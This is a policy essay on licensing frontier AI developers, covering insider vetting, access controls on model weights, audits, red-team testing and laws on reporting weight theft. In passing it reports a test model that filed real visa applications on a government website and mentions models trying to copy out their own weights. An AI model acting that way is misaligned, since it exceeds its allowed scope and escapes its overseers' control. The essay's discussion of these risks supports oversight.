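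Even a very good test would mostly flag loyal people, because so few people are disloyal. Suppose a test catches 90% of disloyal people and wrongly flags 5% of loyal ones. If one person in 1,000 is disloyal, testing 500 people would flag about 25 loyal people and, on average, 0.45 disloyal ones. Only about one flagged person in 57 would be disloyal. A developer that rejected everyone flagged would lose about 25 loyal employees for a small gain in security.

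Vetting is more useful for finding checkable facts, such as a false identity, large hidden debts or an undisclosed job with a foreign competitor. A license could require checks for these before anyone takes a role with power over the weights, and again every year or two. Passing these checks should not be a reason to let someone act alone.

### Foreign researchers

Frontier developers employ many researchers who were born abroad, and a rule that only US citizens could work on advanced models would drive some of them to competitors in other countries. It would also do nothing about disloyal Americans such as Snowden.

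Foreign governments put pressure on people, even entirely loyal ones, through relatives at home, which supporters of a citizenship rule can cite in its defense. But this danger depends more on a person's circumstances than on their passport, since a naturalized citizen may have parents in China and a Chinese citizen may have no close family there. Two-person access also gives employees some protection, because threatening someone achieves less if that person can't copy the weights alone.

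Power reactors don't exclude foreign nationals, but they have to validate a foreign worker's immigration status. A 2026 notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets them consider other information when a federal database returns a misleading result. Defense clearances are much more restrictive, as the rules for a cleared company's managers show.

A statute needs to settle whether developers may restrict access to the weights by national origin or citizenship, because developers can't safely decide this themselves. Federal law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, and it protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from rejection over citizenship status. Both protections have exceptions for certain requirements imposed by law. A developer that decided on its own to deny Chinese-born engineers access to the weights could therefore be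 breaking the law, but a licensing statute could make some restrictions lawful.

The better choice is to assess people individually and reserve any citizenship requirement for a few roles, such as custody of the master keys at SL5. If only 50 people at a company of several thousand can affect where the weights go, most foreign researchers would not need the stricter vetting.

### Slower research

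Requiring approval for every experiment would interrupt researchers' work, as they object. Under the roles above, they could use the model all day through the restricted interface without asking anyone, and only unusual copies would need a second person's approval. If a developer had 20 requests for such copies a day and each took an approver ten minutes, approvals would take a little over three hours a day.

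These controls would most slow researchers who need to modify the model's internal workings in ways a standard interface doesn't allow. A developer could add the operations they need, but this takes engineering time, and some experiments would have to wait. Vetting could also cause delays, since new engineers would be idle for months if an agency required federal clearance investigations for every role. Company checks like those at nuclear reactors would be faster, with federal investigations only for the few most powerful roles.

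### Surveillance and whistleblowers

An insider-threat program can easily become a way to watch critics. An employee who thinks a model is unsafe may download test results, write to a regulator and argue with managers, and a monitoring system could flag all three. The Human Reliability Program's list of warning signs includes hostility toward authority and failure to follow directives, which a manager could apply to almost any persistent critic.

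A license should therefore limit monitoring as well as require it. The developer would log what people do on systems that hold weights or sensitive designs, but would have no right to search their personal phones or track their politics. It could use the logs only to investigate theft and tampering. Employees would also have a protected way to send documents to the licensing agency. Two-person control of the weights would rarely hinder employees who report a safety problem, because few of them need a copy of the model to do so.

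Employees who lose access need a fair way to challenge the decision. Reactor operators offer an independent review, but their own managers conduct it. That would be inadequate for an employee who had accused those managers of hiding a danger. At the Department of Energy, temporary removal is not in itself grounds for cutting someone's pay, and anyone who loses certification permanently can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, with a lawyer and witnesses.

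An AI license could use the same procedure, but it should not copy the rule that the judge must resolve doubts against the employee. Reactor companies also share information about people they have refused, and a refused person can't enter another plant, even under escort, without repeating the full process. There are only a few frontier developers, so a similar arrangement could end a researcher's career over a false accusation. A developer should therefore not be able to share a refusal until the employee has had a hearing.

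## How an agency would verify compliance

A developer can have a good security policy and still leave its server racks unsecured, as the NSA did after the Snowden leaks. An agency therefore needs evidence that the controls work. It could accept the developer's own statement, send private assessors or its own inspectors, keep examiners on site, have a team attack the system, or collect signed attestations from the hardware.

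| Check | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Gaps the developer knows about and admits | Gaps it hasn't noticed or wants to hide |
| Third-party certification | Missing controls from a fixed list | Later changes, and attacks the list doesn't cover |
| Government inspection | Differences between the security plan and actual practice | Whatever happens between visits |
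| Resident examiners | Shortcuts, ignored alarms and growing backlogs | Problems they have got used to or lack the skill to see |
| Hired attackers | Small weaknesses that add up to a way in | Routes they don't try |
| Hardware attestation | Unapproved software on any enrolled machine | Machines outside the system, flaws in approved software, dishonest staff |

Of these methods, only attestation can cover thousands of machines every day, and only a test attack can show whether an intruder could get from a stolen password to the weights. Neither would reveal that an engineer approves every request without reading it, so the agency also needs inspectors who can look around and ask questions.

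### Evidence from other industries

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looks at how such checks have worked elsewhere. It lists eight US security regimes, which cover chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, other defense contracts, cloud services for the government, health records and payment cards. It also draws on interviews in early 2025 with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few of them worked at AI developers at the time.

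The researchers concluded that a regime needs an overseer with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. Regimes that were weak in one of these had more companies falling short. But there was little public data on how secure the regulated companies actually were, so the study couldn't establish which approach gives the best security. It is more useful as a collection of ways that checking goes wrong:

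- **Health records.** The government at first relied mainly on organizations' own assessments. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards.
- **Payment cards.** Some of the scanning tools that assessors used failed to detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses got certificates.
- **Cloud services.** Approvals took so long that some federal agencies used services that didn't have one.
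- **Chemical plants.** The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance.

A shortage of staff made several of these problems worse. The health rules cover more than a million organizations, and the office enforcing them was once down to 60 investigators. An AI agency with a dozen licensees wouldn't have that problem, but it could easily repeat the others, especially the chemical one, because guidance on AI security goes out of date much faster.

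Mitch and colleagues also found that inspectors often act as advisers, helping companies interpret the rules and fix gaps. Such advice would be valuable to a start-up with a small security team. But an inspector who helped design a control shouldn't later decide whether it is good enough.

### How the Pentagon checks its contractors

For a long time, the Defense Department relied on contractors to vouch for their own compliance with its security requirements, and it has tried for years to change that. Contractors often hold controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but which law or policy requires them to protect. Those that do must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. In 2019 the department's inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements. Some lacked multifactor login, and some handled known software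 flaws badly.

One contractor's scores show how far a self-assessment can be from the truth. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142, on a scale that runs down to −203. The company didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. According to the Justice Department, it agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

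The government brought that case under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly deceive the government to get paid and rewards insiders who report the deception. The act would not apply to an AI developer that sold nothing to the government, so a licensing statute would need its own penalty for false certification, and ideally its own rewards for insiders who report it.

To address bad self-assessments, the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which adds outside assessors. The program was mostly on hold from 2022 until late 2024 while the department wrote the regulations. According to Red River's *CMMC Final Rule*, the main rule took effect in December 2024, and a second rule made CMMC status a condition of winning contracts from November 10, 2025. The department planned four phases, ending in November 2028. Phase 1 relied mainly on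 self-assessments. From November 10, 2026, Phase 2 would have required outside certification for most contracts involving controlled unclassified information.

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase 2 before it began and started a 60-day review (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). It said the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defense work. Contractors still have to protect the information, and self-assessments and some government assessments continue.

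The program also needed thousands of assessors but had only around 100, according to experts interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026). *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (SC Media, 2026) reported that by September the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, over half of which supported the pause. In late October its task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the program, according to *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026).

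Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the Pentagon, disputed that the program was failing and argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) described two industry surveys, published in August, which found that contractors had become more confident about their compliance but their ability to prove it had not kept up. The companies behind the surveys sell security and compliance services, so they have an interest in that finding, but it fits what the inspector general found in 2019.

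Most criticism of CMMC concerns small suppliers and has little relevance to a developer that spends billions of dollars a year. But Kirsten Davies, the department's current chief information officer, wants the program to depend less on assessments at a single point in time, and that criticism does apply to AI. A certificate that lasts for years would be a poor guide to the security of a developer that adds a data center every few months.

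An AI agency should also avoid copying CMMC's passing mark. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* notes that a self-assessed score of 88 is enough for conditional status. The maximum is 110, so a contractor could lack 22 requirements if each cost one point. A thief may need only one of those gaps to steal model weights, so a license should list the requirements a developer must meet regardless of its score, such as multifactor login for anyone who can access the weights.

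### What a sample can miss

Assessors who are short of time check only part of a list. Suppose a developer fails to meet 5 of 110 requirements, and an assessor picks 20 at random. The chance that the sample includes none of the five is:

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (110 × 109 × 108 × 107 × 106) ≈ 0.36

If an assessor checks a random sample of 20 of the 110 requirements, a developer that fails five of the 110 would pass about 36% of the time. The assessor would have to check 49 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five failures. If the developer fails only one requirement, a sample of 20 would miss it 82% of the time. The assessor would have to check 105 to have a 95% chance of finding it, so it makes more sense to check all 110.

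An assessor who checks every requirement still usually has to sample the machines. If 5 of 2,000 servers have a dangerous setting and the assessor examines 50 at random, the chance of missing all five is about 88%. Software can check that setting on all 2,000 servers overnight, so the agency should use automated scans for anything a program can read and use inspectors for the rest. It should also test the scanner by planting a few known faults and checking whether it finds them.

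Sampling still makes sense for records such as access approvals, where someone has to read the request and judge whether it was justified. The inspector should choose the sample and announce it only on arrival, because a developer that knows in advance which 20 approvals the agency will read can fix only those.

### Four ways to organize the checking

Mitch and colleagues sketch four arrangements for AI, three with binding requirements and one without.

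| Arrangement | Who has to take part | Who checks | What a developer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Developers of high-risk models | Government inspectors and attack teams | Money, and permission to train or deploy |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Accredited private assessors | Federal business |
| Industry consortium | Developers that choose to join | Private auditors whom the consortium accredits | Its certificate and some reputation |
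| Assisted self-regulation | Nobody | The developer, with government help if it wants it | Nothing |

The government-enforced version is closest to a license. A developer would register its model, assess itself and submit a security plan. A regulator in the Commerce Department would review the plan and carry out inspections, and could halt training or deployment after repeated or severe violations. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would face regular audits and simulated attacks by the government. Developers of models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations would face a yearly audit, and the rest would certify their own compliance.

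The middle tier starts far too low. OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the agency would spend its time auditing people whose models are weaker than those anyone can download. Mitch and colleagues offer the thresholds only as examples, and an agency could drop the lower two tiers without losing much.

Federal-use authorization would be quicker to set up, because the White House could do it through purchasing rules. But the government buys access to only a copy of the model. Mitch and colleagues point out that agencies already use several frontier models through approved cloud services, which lets developers avoid applying all the controls to their own development environments. A thief could steal the same weights from those environments. To prevent this, an authorization would need to cover every place that holds the weights, but a developer that found this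 too expensive could stop selling to the government.

The consortium would know the technology best, but its members would write their own rules and decide whether to publish one another's failures. Payment card companies make a similar arrangement work because merchants need to accept cards, whereas an AI developer could leave the consortium and keep operating as before.

Assisted self-regulation would give developers useful support, such as government attack teams, help with vetting staff and better standards. An agency could offer its licensees the same support, because none of it conflicts with a license.

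Mitch and colleagues rate the government-enforced version highest for security and compliance and worst for the burden on industry, though these ratings are judgments. They don't recommend any one arrangement, because they think the choice depends on how dangerous AI is. But for licensing the choice is fairly easy, since only the government-enforced version can stop a developer that doesn't want to take part.

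### Outsiders inside the companies

In 2026 developers began to let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the nonprofit METR had started to get employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the six-person team company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company can't veto what the team publishes but can require it to redact certain sensitive information.

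In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had still seen the evidence and could share its overall conclusions, but readers had less evidence with which to check its reasoning. A government agency could avoid this problem by receiving the full report in confidence.

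OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Probably none of these people are checking whether a thief could take the weights. The four organizations are known for studying how models behave and how they work internally, and METR's November report was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the evaluators' job as verifying safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment. That description could cover security, since Anthropic's commitments include it. But testing a network takes different skills from testing a model, and a licensing agency shouldn't count these arrangements as security inspections unless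 the agreements explicitly include such inspections and the teams include security specialists.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

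The point about authority seems the strongest. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports protects what METR publishes, but a company that invites an evaluator in can also end the arrangement. The evaluator's ties to the company matter a great deal when it is judging whether security is good enough, and less when it is checking facts that someone else can check again.

### Resident examiners

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But a bank, unlike an AI company, can't remove its supervisors. The supervisors work for the government, which has a legal right to see the bank's records and can order it to change its practices. The NRC has similarly kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants for decades.

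Nuclear and bank regulators both try to keep examiners from getting too close to the companies they oversee. The NRC has traditionally moved its resident inspectors to another site after seven years at most. Senior bank examiners have to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. An AI agency would need stricter limits because there are few developers and they pay well. It could move its examiners every two years and bar them from working for any licensee for a year or two after they leave.

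Examiners who are on site every day can still miss serious problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades at its London office, even though its main federal regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank. Examiners who depend on a company's own summaries can miss whatever the summaries leave out, so resident examiners at an AI developer should read the access logs and alarm records directly, using accounts that can't change the logs or reach the weights.

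Placing two resident inspectors at each of a dozen developers would take only 24 people. They could watch how long alarms go unanswered, whether the second person on an approval actually reads it, and whether a new data center goes into service before anyone has updated the security plan. A yearly inspection would find these problems months late.

### Testing resistance to a state

It is hard to see who could confirm that a developer meets SL4. The standard requires the developer to stop an intelligence service that can assign 100 people to the attack for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks. A team of ten hired to test the defenses for eight weeks puts in 80 person-weeks, about 1.5% of that. If the team fails to reach the weights, the agency learns only that an attacker much weaker than the intelligence service would probably fail too.

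Repeating the test adds only limited assurance. Even if each test were as strong as a state operation and had a 20% chance of success, three attempts in a row would all fail about half the time. To be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 5%, the agency would need to see 59 independent attempts fail, and no agency will run 59 year-long operations against one company.

A better approach is to give the agency's testers a head start, on the assumption that a state has already managed the difficult first steps. The agency could hand its team an employee's account, then an administrator's, and then control of a server close to the weights. If the remaining defenses hold each time, the developer doesn't depend on any single layer. The team should also get the system's design and code, as RAND's SL3 list already requires, to save it the months that an intelligence service would spend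 learning how the system works.

Government hackers are well suited to the hardest tests. Mitch and colleagues suggest teams from the NSA or CISA, which already test defense contractors for free. They know how foreign intelligence services operate, partly from classified information. But the NSA may not want to use its best tools on a company's network, where monitoring could record them. Passing would then show only that the developer withstood the tools the NSA was willing to use. The license should therefore describe the test and not call the developer secure against state attackers.

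AI may make frequent testing much cheaper. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, notes that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. An agency could run such models against a developer's outer defenses every week and use human teams to test its defenses against bribery, break-ins and tampering with suppliers.

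Assessors also lack agreed standards for many of the stronger protections. When Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of guidance, they found no detailed standard for several important ones, including monitoring how software uses the weights and trying to copy the weights out as a test. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same system. Until standards exist, the agency should publish its own pass marks, such as the longest a test theft may run before someone stops it.

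Hardware attestation covers only enrolled servers. An agency that relied on it would also have to compare the servers sending reports with electricity use, purchase records and what its inspectors can see, to find any that nobody enrolled. Mitch and colleagues also noted in 2025 that nobody had yet used confidential computing at the scale of frontier training.

### Who assesses and who pays them

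If a developer chooses and pays its assessor, the assessor has a reason to be lenient, since a strict one may not be hired again. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. That is the right rule, but Anthropic set it for itself. An agency could make it binding by collecting a fee from every licensee and assigning assessors from an approved list. The agency would also bar assessors from selling other services to the developers they assess, and would repeat a few assessments each year to see whether it got the same result.

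Conflicts of interest can also work in the opposite direction. A security company that finds problems may hope to sell the solution, and an attack team learns things about one developer that rival developers would want to know. The ban on selling other services would help with both problems.

Few people can do this work, and the developers want to hire them too. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI, though a third went to a California state agency. Singer and colleagues say California will need to strengthen its whole system for evaluation and assessment.

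Ordinary federal salaries stop at about $200,000 a year, far less than a senior security engineer can earn at a frontier developer. Congress lets bank regulators set their own pay, and it could let this agency do the same. If the agency employed 40 specialists at a full cost of $500,000 each, it would spend $20 million a year, or less than $2 million for each of a dozen licensees. People who have just left a developer would be among the best candidates, but they should not work on their former employer's case for a couple of years, especially if they still own its stock.

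### Inspectors and reports as targets

An inspection report describes security weaknesses that an attacker could use to steal the developer's model weights. An agency with a dozen such reports would be a better target than any single company, and its own network might be easier to enter.

This nearly happened in one of the industries in the RAND study. In January 2024 hackers broke into the online system that CISA used to collect security plans and vulnerability assessments from chemical plants. They got in through a flaw in a remote-access product, the kind of weakness that inspectors look for. CISA found no evidence that they had taken the files, but it had to warn the plants that the hackers might have seen them.

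The agency should keep as few details of a developer's security as possible. Inspectors could read network diagrams and test results on the developer's premises and leave without copies. The agency's file would hold the conclusion, the deadline for each repair and a reference number, while the developer would keep the details in a sealed record that it couldn't alter. Where the agency has to hold details, it should protect them at least as well as the law requires the developer to protect the weights.

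Inspectors are also targets for intelligence services, which could bribe or blackmail a resident examiner to learn which alarms don't work. An examiner who moves between companies could reveal such weaknesses at several of them. Inspectors should go through the same vetting as the developer's most trusted staff. They should have no access to the weights, since they can confirm that two people approved each copy of the file without opening it.

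## Reporting stolen weights and security incidents

An agency's inspectors will seldom be present when someone steals a developer's weights, so the agency has to rely on the developer to report the theft. A reporting law must specify what triggers a report, how sure the developer must be before reporting, when the report is due, who receives it, what it must contain, who may read it, and the penalty for not reporting. The trigger matters most. Under the three state laws on frontier AI, a foreign government could steal a developer's best model without the developer ever having to report the theft.

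### Theft that counts only if it hurts someone

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this includes accessing, changing, or exfiltrating (copying out) model weights without authorization, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A California State Assembly committee analysis gives the same wording. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments added this limit, so it was presumably deliberate.

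The rest of the definition doesn't cover a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone. A developer must also report a catastrophic risk that has come true, but only if it has caused harm. The law sets a faster, 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if they are critical safety incidents, which such a theft is not. On a plain reading, a developer that learned terrorists had its weights and planned to use them would have no duty under SB 53 to tell anybody.

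Even if a theft led to an injury, the developer might never find out, because it can't see what a thief does with the copy. The developer normally has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so the reporting period could start years after the theft.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that also includes damage to or loss of property, which arguably covers stolen weights. But that definition only affects which employees the chapter protects, not what the company must report.

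The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also don't require developers to report a theft of weights that injures nobody. Both shorten the deadline for reportable incidents to 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) counts among the marked departures from California's law. New York's new AI office can add some reporting duties by rule, such as follow-ups after an incident, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. It might be able to use that power to require reports of some thefts that injure nobody.

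Incident reports should go to someone better equipped than a state emergency office. Such an office can do little about a foreign intelligence service, and every report is another document for hackers to steal. Those concerns lend some support to a narrow reporting trigger, but they don't justify doing without the reports. A reporting duty should also appeal to people who dislike detailed regulation, because it doesn't prescribe any particular defense. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

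### Theft as an incident in itself

The July text of the FRONTIER Act no longer requires an injury, so any unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights must be reported. This may be too broad, since an engineer who opened a weight file without approval and copied nothing would trigger a report. It is also too narrow in one respect, because someone who steals a login and runs an unreleased model has probably not accessed its weights. The bill would therefore probably not cover the contractors who got a key to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April.

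The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, is more precise about theft. Moran introduced it in the House on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Secretary would decide which models and developers it covers. They would have to report:

- unauthorized access to weights, theft of them, or an attempt that had a credible prospect of success;
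- evidence that weights have left or that someone has materially compromised them;
- behavior suggesting that a model is trying to move weights out on its own, outside a testing environment;
- near misses that would have posed a serious risk and failed only by luck.

The exception for testing could leave real incidents unreported. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model that Anthropic was testing failed to load a practice copy of a government form, found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The case did not involve weights, but it shows that a model's actions during a test can reach real systems. A license should therefore require a report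 whenever a model's attempt to move weights could have reached a real network, even if the developer classified the exercise as a test.

The EU's Code of Practice sets a separate reporting deadline for each kind of incident. A company that has signed the Code has 2 days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm, such as to health or property. The Code counts exfiltration of the weights as a cybersecurity breach, whether by a thief or by the model itself. A short deadline is sensible for a theft because the thief may still be inside the network. After the first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

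| Text | Does theft alone count? | How sure must the developer be? | Deadline | Main recipient | Maximum penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | It has discovered the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
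| Illinois act, from 2027 | No | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Reasonable likelihood | 5 days | European AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce | $1 million a day |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Reasonable belief | 7 days, or less if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Commerce Secretary | $2 million a day |

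The three state laws require all frontier developers to report incidents, but they fine only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Older reporting duties

Defense contractors have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about a cyber incident affecting the sensitive information they hold. The rule covers cases in which unauthorized copying "may have occurred", so contractors can't wait for proof. They must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that investigators can examine them.

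Nuclear deadlines are much shorter. A company licensed to hold even a gram of plutonium or enriched uranium must call the NRC within an hour of discovering a loss, a theft or an attempted theft. A power reactor's operator has four hours to report a suspected cyberattack by someone with access to the reactor's protected systems, and eight hours to report signs that someone is gathering information for one.

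Congress created a broader reporting duty in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, companies must report a major incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. The proposed rule would probably cover large AI developers as part of the information technology sector.

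### An unexplained 300-gigabyte transfer

Suppose a developer's best model has 600 billion weights, so a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight is 300 gigabytes. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the security team finds that 300 gigabytes went to an unfamiliar address over the weekend. The transfer may have been a misdirected backup, but the team thinks there is a 40% chance that the weights left the developer's network.

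| Rule | Must the developer report now? | To whom, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois act | No, and not even once it is certain, unless someone is hurt | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably | AI Office, by Saturday |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Arguably | Under Secretary of Commerce, by 9 a.m. Thursday |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably | Commerce Secretary, by the next Monday |
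| Defense contractor rule | Yes, if the file held defense information that the rule covers | Pentagon, by 9 a.m. Thursday |
| Critical-infrastructure act | Arguably, once the final rule is in force | CISA, by 9 a.m. Thursday |
| Nuclear theft rule, if the weights were plutonium | Only after it discovers a loss, theft or attempt | NRC, within an hour |

None of these texts sets a percentage for "reasonable belief", so a lawyer could argue that a company doesn't believe its weights were exfiltrated if it thinks they probably weren't. The company might still have to report under the FRONTIER Act, where access is enough, if its team thinks someone probably accessed the weights without permission. The AI Incident Reporting Act avoids part of the problem by making evidence of exfiltration reportable. A log of a 300-gigabyte transfer is evidence even if the transfer turns out to have an innocent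 explanation.

The wording also affects how hard a developer investigates. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns facts that would justify a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A developer therefore can't postpone the deadline by delaying its conclusion, but it might be able to do so by not looking for the facts.

Even a 72-hour deadline would be far too long if the transfer were still running, because 300 gigabytes can be copied out in less than seven hours at 100 megabits a second. A license could require a phone call within an hour when data appears to be leaving, and within 24 hours when the developer can't explain a past transfer. To prevent disputes over whether the developer believed a theft had occurred, it could set a measurable trigger, such as unexplained outgoing data that adds up to a tenth of the smallest usable copy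 over 90 days. For a 300-gigabyte copy, that is 30 gigabytes.

Under such a rule, six of every ten reports like this one would be false alarms, if the team's estimate is right. An agency with a dozen licensees can handle those false alarms much more easily than late reports of the four real incidents.

### What the report contains and who gets it

The state laws require only the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and, in most cases, whether it involved internal use of the model. The AI Incident Reporting Act also requires any known or suspected attacker, the method of attack, the weakness the attacker used and the implications for national security. After a weight theft, the agency would also need to know immediately which version was stolen, whether the file was encrypted, whether the thief also got the key, and whether the intruder could still be inside the system.

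California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would all accept reports from the public too. This could matter because an outside researcher might find the weights for sale before the developer notices the theft.

An incident report can easily reach more people than need its details. The FRONTIER Act lets every state attorney general opt in to receive reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act requires the Secretary to inform four party leaders and six committee chairs in Congress, within 48 hours if the report concerns imminent or ongoing serious harm. These people should learn that a theft happened, but few of them need to know which flaw the thief used. A license should make the licensing agency the single point of contact and require it to alert the FBI and CISA immediately.

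### What developers have disclosed so far

Nobody outside government can tell how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the state's first annual summary isn't due until 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. All three states will anonymize and combine the reports, and the summaries will include almost nothing about weight theft as long as theft alone isn't a reportable incident.

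The best-known disclosures of 2026 concern what models did. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications and other unintended actions during testing to the government. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process, as Hoefer reports. The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary incident-response practices. Congress has set no penalty for developers that ignore the task force's demand, though doing so might anger the White House.

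OpenAI's 2023 breach, in which a hacker got into its internal messaging system, shows what can happen when a company has no duty to report. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told the staff and the board in April 2023. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right about the hacker, but the government had no chance to check.

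The same breach would probably still not require a report under any of the American texts, because the hacker took design discussions rather than weights. The EU Code might cover it as a serious cybersecurity breach. A license that protects training code and design documents should also require developers to report their theft, though the deadline could be longer when only a few messages are stolen.

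### Why a developer might stay silent

A license makes reporting riskier for the developer, because the agency that receives the report can also take the license away. Suppose a report would lead to a suspension that costs the developer $500 million. If the developer stays silent and the agency finds out a year later, it faces the same suspension plus $365 million in fines, at the FRONTIER Act's maximum rate. Staying silent is cheaper on average unless the chance that the agency finds out is above about 58% (500/865).

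If the developer could report promptly and pay only $50 million for repairs and downtime, the break-even chance would fall to about 6%. These figures are invented, but they show why treating honest reports leniently can encourage reporting more than raising the fines for silence. An agency may be unlikely to detect a theft that the developer itself barely noticed.

The AI Incident Reporting Act contains a strong safe harbor, a rule that protects people who report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use the information in it to regulate or punish the developer. Agencies could still use the report to prevent harm and to enforce the reporting duty, and they could punish the developer using evidence they obtained independently. The reporting section of the FRONTIER Act keeps reports confidential but has no similar limit on how the government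 may use them.

The AI Incident Reporting Act leaves unclear whether suspending a license would count as punishing the developer or as preventing harm. A licensing statute should specify that the agency may use a report to order repairs or take exposed weights offline, but not to impose a fine or revoke the license. The Pentagon's contracting rules are more limited, providing that a reported incident is not by itself evidence of inadequate security.

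A safe harbor would prevent people injured by a stolen model from using the developer's report in a lawsuit, and it might let a careless company escape punishment by confessing. If an inspector examined a server only after reading the report, lawyers would argue about whether the evidence was independent of it. The protection should therefore cover only developers that report on time, preserve the evidence, and have neither lied to inspectors nor ignored an earlier order to fix the same weakness.

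Employees who report their own mistakes also need protection, because a company can't report incidents that its staff hide from it. An engineer who has copied weights to a laptop for convenience may delete the file and tell no one. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. Pilots send reports of their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

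Near misses are also worth collecting because confirmed thefts will probably be too rare to teach an agency much, while failed attempts may be common. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers only near misses that the developer's own safeguards didn't stop, such as a thief who reached the weights but ran out of storage. An agency would also want to know about serious attempts that the safeguards did stop, because five developers reporting the same trick in one month would suggest an organized campaign. Developers could report these attempts in a confidential monthly list, without penalty.

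### After a confirmed theft

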